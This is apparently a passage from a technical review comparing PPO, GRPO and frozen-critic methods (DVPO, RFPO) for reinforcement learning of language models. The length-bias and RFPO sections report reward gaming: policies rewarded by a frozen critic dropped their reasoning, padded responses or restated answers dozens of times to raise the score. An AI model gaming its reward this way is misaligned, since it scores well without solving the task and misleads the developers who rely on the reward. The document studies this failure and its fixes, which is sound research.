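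They describe each method with two numbers. The *alignment* $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true policy gradient, so a method whose average points in exactly the right direction has $c = 1$. The *noise scale* $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from one response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. In a batch of $B$ responses, noise increases the expected squared length of the gradient by a factor of $1+\nu/B$ without adding anything, on average, in the right direction. The expected cosine between the batch's gradient and the true one is therefore about

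$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

The formula leaves out the gradient's length because common optimizers largely rescale it. With small batches, noise dominates, and the method with the larger $c^2/\nu$ does better. As the batch size grows, the cosine approaches its upper limit, $c$.

Suppose, for illustration, that PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 400$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$.

| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
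|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2,444 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 16,384 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO. If $q$ is the square of GRPO's alignment divided by the square of PPO's, here $1/0.64 = 1.5625$, then

$$B^{*} = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - q\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{q-1} = \frac{2{,}000 - 1.5625\times400}{0.5625} \approx 2{,}444$$

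If PPO relied less on bootstrapping, its alignment might rise to 0.95 and its noise scale to 1,000, and the crossover would move to about 8,300. If PPO's alignment reached 1 and its noise stayed below GRPO's, GRPO would never overtake it, though the two would become nearly equal in large batches.

Task length matters because a single final reward is the only training signal for every action. Wei and colleagues prove that when the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of a simple policy gradient is at most proportional to the number of actions. This is an upper limit, so a longer task does not necessarily have higher variance. If a longer task did double both noise scales, the crossover would also double, to about 4,900.

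The researchers tested the account on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run. The networks were tiny, which let them estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. As tasks grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 on the pendulum. PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO on HalfCheetah. Its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons, so the critic did not always reduce noise.

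### Results at different batch sizes

Of the more than 1,200 training runs, 96 used language models. In the mathematics runs, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model worked on command-line tasks for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO and GRPO used the same policy loss and the same number of responses per update, but PPO used one response per prompt while GRPO usually used sixteen.

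PPO used length-adaptive GAE with three levels of bootstrapping. The outcome's weight in the first token's advantage was about 0.00005 with heavy bootstrapping, 0.14 with moderate and 0.51 with light. The table gives average test scores in percent.

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
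| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, PPO's best version led by 2.7 points with batches of 4 and by 1.9 with batches of 16. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO clearly beat the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO and tied with the other versions. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points until the batch size reached 2,048, where all three methods scored within 0.6 points of one another. GRPO never clearly beat a lightly or moderately bootstrapped PPO in the language-model runs, so the reason to use it at large batch sizes is that it avoids the computation needed to train a critic.

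The control tasks show the effect of length more directly. On the pendulum, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 when the task had 5 actions, 256 when it had 25 and 65,536 when it had 200. On the longest HalfCheetah task, PPO with moderate or light bootstrapping still led GRPO at a batch size of 65,536. The comparison between mathematics and terminal work suggests the same effect, but those settings also differ in model, domain and type of reward.

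### GPU-hours

A critic adds computation to each response, but it can also reduce the number of responses needed. On terminal tasks, moderately bootstrapped PPO scored 33.8 with batches of 128, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 342 GPU-hours, with batches of 512, to reach 32.9. Generating responses took about 80% of GRPO's computing time on these tasks, so using a quarter as many greatly reduced the total.

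These figures leave out the one-time pretraining of the critic, which took about 50 GPU-hours for terminal tasks. Counting all of it toward this one run would bring PPO's total to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. For mathematics, pretraining took only half an hour.

With batches of 2,048, the advantage reversed, and GRPO matched both versions of PPO on terminal tasks with 18% to 29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO with batches of 1,024 had the highest average of any run and used less computation than any run with batches of 4,096.

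Every terminal run made 200 updates, so a batch four times as large meant four times as many responses. The researchers did not try GRPO with small batches and more updates, which might have reached a score of 33 in fewer than 342 GPU-hours. They also kept the policy's learning rate the same at every batch size, although larger batches can often support a higher one. The GPU-hours therefore compare these particular runs and don't show the least compute each method needs to reach a given score.

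### Limits of the comparison

Wei and colleagues used one small starting model for mathematics and another for terminal tasks, and did not vary the size of the critic. A stronger policy or a smaller critic could move the crossover. Each terminal result comes from a single training run. The reported uncertainty reflects repeated testing of the finished policy, and training with another random seed might change the result by more than that. The mathematics results are more reliable because each averages three runs.

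All the main PPO runs used privileged critics, which were given the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in terminal tasks. In mathematics, the extra information greatly improved the critic's predictions but hardly changed the resulting policy. Late in training, the privileged critic explained 97% of the variance in outcomes at the last token, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic, but the two policies' test averages were within 0.3 points of each other. The researchers did not repeat this check on terminal tasks, where PPO's lead was largest and the hidden tests may have helped the critic more.

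None of the language-model runs used a reward model trained on human preferences. In RLHF, a critic would usually have no reference answer as input, and chat responses are much shorter than terminal sessions. If the noise scale grows with length as it did in the control tasks, GRPO should catch up at smaller batches on chat than on agent work. Testing this would require repeating the comparison with a learned reward and including Dr. GRPO as well as GRPO, because the scores would be continuous.

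## Freezing the critic and using it as the reward

Much of the memory and compute a critic needs goes to updating it throughout the run. A developer who trains the critic in advance and then freezes it still has to run it on every response, but does not have to store its gradients and optimizer states. A frozen critic can also replace the reward model or the answer checker, because its prediction at the end of a response is a score for that response.

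### Training one value model in advance

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO) for RLHF. DVPO replaces both the reward model and the critic with one *global value model*, which is trained first and then frozen while only the policy is trained.

The main dataset is UltraFeedback, in which several language models answer each prompt and GPT-4 scores the answers. The value model learns to predict the score at every token, using fully bootstrapped targets, as with $\lambda = 0$. Giving preferred answers +1 and rejected ones −1 worked about as well as using GPT-4's scores, so ordinary preference labels are enough.

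The value model's input also includes sample questions and answers from the policy it is evaluating, which give some indication of how that policy behaves. *$V_0$* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict a policy's success from the prompt alone, without retraining the value model.

During policy training, PPO's clipped objective uses the value model's output at each token directly as the advantage. Huang and colleagues compared DVPO with PPO, DPO, GRPO and ReMax, which samples one extra response per prompt as a baseline. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests.

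| Arena-Hard score | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.4 | 10.3 | 12.6 | 20.6 |
| ReMax | 12.2 | 8.9 | 21.9 | 30.8 |
| GRPO | 13.4 | 10.4 | 21.8 | 34.1 |
| DPO | – | – | 16.3 | 32.6 |
| PPO | 13.5 | 11.7 | 19.4 | 36.3 |
| DVPO | 15.1 | 11.8 | 24.7 | 39.2 |

DVPO had the highest score in every column, though it beat PPO by only 0.1 points on the 8-billion-parameter base model. On that model, DVPO used 60 gigabytes of memory per GPU and took 48 seconds per step, compared with 79 gigabytes and 70 seconds for PPO. GRPO, which also trains no critic, used 64 gigabytes and took 58 seconds, so most of DVPO's memory saving came from not training one. DVPO reached its best reward after about 800 steps, compared with 1,250 for PPO.

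### Whether a frozen value model goes out of date

Huang and colleagues argue that training a critic during PPO is redundant because a fixed reward model supplies no new human judgements. There are no new judgements, but PPO's critic also learns from the policy's new responses, which show how the policy now continues from each prefix. The paper's proof that DVPO and PPO make nearly the same updates relies on a doubtful assumption, that both value estimates are close to the true values for the current policy.

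Suppose a policy can start a problem with algebra or by trial and error. When the value model was trained, policies succeeded 40% of the time after starting with algebra and 50% after starting with trial and error. If the current policy now succeeds 80% of the time with algebra, the outdated value model will still score trial and error higher. In ordinary PPO with $\lambda = 1$, the observed reward would correct this. DVPO has no observed reward during policy training, so its value model partly defines the objective as well as guiding the policy towards it.

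The paper's tests of the value model do not settle the question. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the Llama 3 8B value model preferred the better answer 68.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the critic from a finished PPO run. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%. But other models wrote those answers, whereas PPO trains its critic to predict rewards for responses from the policy being trained. Huang and colleagues did not measure the value model's accuracy on responses from the policy they had trained with it. They acknowledge that guidance from a fixed value model may fail if conditions change a lot, and suggest updating the model with new preference data.

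Some indirect evidence suggests that staleness did little harm in these runs. Arena-Hard scores stayed between 37.5 and 39.2 as the KL coefficient varied from 0.01 to 0.10, so loosening the limit on the policy's movement did not lower them much.

### How well a trained critic ranks responses

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, went further and used a frozen critic as the explicit reward. They call the method Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), although the critic learned from automatically checked answers. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics for 800 steps using ordinary PPO with $\lambda = 1$, and the critic learned from 563,200 checked responses. They then froze the step-800 critic and resumed training the policy from step 700 without the answer checker.

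The researchers measured how well the critic ranks responses using AUC, the probability that it scores a correct response above an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across ten versions of the policy, the frozen critic's AUC was 0.96 when the two responses could come from any problems and 0.84 when they came from the same problem. Always preferring the shorter of two responses to the same problem gave 0.58.

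The critic's AUC within a problem was 0.83 among unfinished responses, which had hit the length limit, and 0.75 among finished ones. Comparisons between finished and unfinished responses raise the combined AUC to 0.84. These comparisons are easy because only 8% to 14% of the unfinished responses counted as correct.

Li and colleagues also showed the critic only the beginning of each response and compared its scores with the eventual outcomes.

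| Tokens read | AUC, any problems | AUC, same problem | AUC, same problem, response still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3,072 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

After 256 tokens, the critic could already predict which problems the policy would solve, but could barely distinguish between attempts at the same problem. This agrees with the earlier finding that critics predict difficulty more easily than progress. The last figure in the right-hand column is based on only 30 problems, and an unfinished response may already contain its answer.

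### The length bias

The critic gave longer responses lower scores. Its average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for those that hit the length limit. Accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.14 over the same range, so most of the decline was justified. But the score also fell with length among correct responses, from 0.92 to 0.61 before the limit, and among incorrect ones, from 0.37 to 0.17.

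A critic can acquire this bias by minimizing its prediction error. Suppose 90% of short responses are correct and 20% of long ones are, and the critic can't check the answers. Its squared error is lowest if it predicts 0.9 for every short response and 0.2 for every long one. These predictions are useful as long as the policy writes the same mixture of responses. But if they become the reward, the policy can gain 0.7 by writing a short response instead of a long one, whether or not the answer is right.

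The same error therefore has different consequences in the critic's two roles. With $\lambda = 1$, an error in the baseline cancels on average and costs only efficiency, because the policy needs more responses to learn the same amount. If the critic's score for a finished response is the reward, write it as the true reward plus an error, $v(y) = R(y) + e(y)$. The policy gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[v(y)] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)] + \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[e(y)]$$

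and the second term trains the policy to write responses that the critic overrates, as in the overoptimisation of a reward model.

When Li and colleagues rewarded a policy with the raw score, the policy largely stopped reasoning. Responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The gap between the average score and the true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70, and accuracy on test problems had fallen 17 points by step 100 and 32 points by step 230. This run used an earlier policy and critic, but responses also became 35% shorter in 87 steps when the run was repeated with the final pair.

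### Correcting for length and adding a threshold

RFPO changes the score in two ways before using it as a reward, both fitted on 512 checked responses from the starting policy. The researchers sorted these responses into ten groups by length. For each group, they calculated how far the average score of its correct responses was from the average for all correct responses, did the same for incorrect responses, and averaged the two differences to get the correction $b(\ell)$ for length $\ell$. Treating correct and incorrect responses separately preserves the gap in score between them.

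The final reward is 1 if the corrected score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat r(y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\,v(y) - b(\ell) > \tau\,\big]$$

Li and colleagues chose $\tau = 0.5215$ so that the share of responses that passed matched the share that were correct, 53.5%. The rule agreed with the answer checker on 93.4% of the 512 responses. Suppose correct responses in one length group score 0.10 below their overall average and incorrect ones score 0.06 below theirs. The correction is then −0.08, and subtracting it raises a raw score of 0.46 to 0.54, which passes.

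The correction leaves some bias, and the threshold limits how much the policy can gain from it. Without a threshold, any change in length that raises the score by 0.01 also raises the reward by 0.01. With a threshold, raising a response's score from 0.60 to 0.90 doesn't change its reward, and only responses near the threshold can get a higher reward by exploiting the bias.

Four runs without the threshold show how the policy drifts. Li and colleagues measured each correction's strength by comparing how much it varied within a group of responses with the score gap between correct and incorrect responses. The starting policy scored 21.2% on AIME 2026, and ordinary PPO peaked at 25.0%.

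| Strength of length correction | Change in response length | Best AIME 2026 score (%) | Final AIME 2026 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2 | 16.2 |

The run with the strongest correction did better than ordinary PPO for a while, which suggests that the threshold discards useful information in the continuous score. Its responses then grew until 97% of them hit the length limit. By step 250, a response stated its answer 68 times on average, up from about twice at the start.

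With both the correction and the threshold, response length stayed within 13% of its starting value in three runs of 310 to 378 steps. With the threshold alone, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. Some exploitation probably remained even with both. The share of responses that earned the reward was at most 1 point above the true success rate at the start and about 5 points above it by step 300.

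### RFPO's results and costs

RFPO and ordinary PPO started from the same policy, which averaged 40.0% on four tests. After 300 steps, RFPO averaged 41.1% and PPO 41.8%. Because PPO gained so little, the comparison was unlikely to reveal a large difference between the two methods. On the training problems, PPO raised the true success rate from 52.2% to 55.8%, while RFPO raised it from about 52% to between 53% and 54%.

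Unlike the DVPO study, this study tested whether the frozen critic went out of date. The critic's AUC on the policies' own responses showed no significant trend over 310 steps, except in the run where responses grew until almost none finished. But this AUC compares responses across different problems, so it mostly measures how well the critic tells easy problems from hard ones. It might stay high even if the critic became worse at comparing attempts at the same problem.

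RFPO can reward unfinished responses, which saves time when responses are long. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the training responses were unfinished. RFPO still averaged 47.6% on test problems over the run, compared with 46.6% for PPO with the same limit. It used 264 GPU-hours, and PPO used 327. PPO with a limit of 5,120 tokens averaged 48.3% but used 388 GPU-hours.

This saving has a limit. When the researchers capped responses at 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% finished, and only 21% of those the critic scored above the threshold were correct. A policy trained on the raw score under this cap fell from 49.1% to 39.1% on test problems.

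At the 5,120-token limit, freezing the critic saved 107 GPU-hours per 300-step run. Preparing the critic had taken 939 GPU-hours, so a developer who trained one only for this purpose would need about nine such runs to save as much compute as the preparation used. In this study, the same preparation also produced the starting policy. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest reusing one critic across many runs to spread out the compute used for pretraining.

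RFPO's safeguards do not carry over directly to human feedback. Fitting them requires responses marked right or wrong, which preference labels do not provide. A critic trained on a reward model's scores would also add its own errors to the reward model's.

### Whether the critic or the policy update causes instability

Li and colleagues also argue that large, noisy policy updates make PPO unstable on long responses, and that researchers have wrongly blamed the critic. Their evidence comes from 74 of their own runs. They counted a run as failed if the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell below 35% of its starting value or rose above 180% of it.

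| Policy updates per batch | Runs | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| More than one | 29 | 23 |
| One, with smaller batches | 20 | 8 |
| One, with 1,024 responses | 25 | 0 |

The pattern is striking, but the runs also differed in their starting policies, length limits, clipping ranges and rewards. Only runs in the group that never failed used the corrected reward with a threshold. The definition of failure ignores accuracy, so runs whose test scores collapsed could still count as stable.

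Other studies changed the critic while leaving the policy update alone. Yuan and colleagues blamed the critic after PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ collapsed, and removing only value pretraining from the later VAPO recipe brought the collapse back. The EasyPPO experiments of Zhou and colleagues are a more direct challenge to Li and colleagues, because their runs already made one policy update per batch and used $\lambda = 1$. Some of these runs still collapsed with an ordinary critic update, but none collapsed with EasyPPO's. Li and colleagues could attribute the collapses to batches that were too small, at 512 responses, but the policy trained with the *Start Classifying* critic also declined on the search task, which used 1,024 responses per batch.

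*Best Practice Critic Optimization* supports both sides. At $\lambda = 1$, a new clipping rule for the policy was enough, but at $\lambda = 0.99$ the critic also had to be fixed. Its stable runs made four policy updates per batch, so several updates don't necessarily make training unstable. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) also reports stable training with two, four and eight updates per batch, provided that the developers clipped the updates and controlled which parts of the network processed each token.

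The two explanations overlap because the critic's errors affect the policy only through the policy's updates. A large batch can average out much of the noise that a poor critic adds, but not the bias from bootstrapping. Small updates would probably have slowed but not prevented the collapse that Yuan and colleagues saw. An experiment that varied both the number of policy updates and the critic's training would show how much each contributes, but none of these studies ran one.
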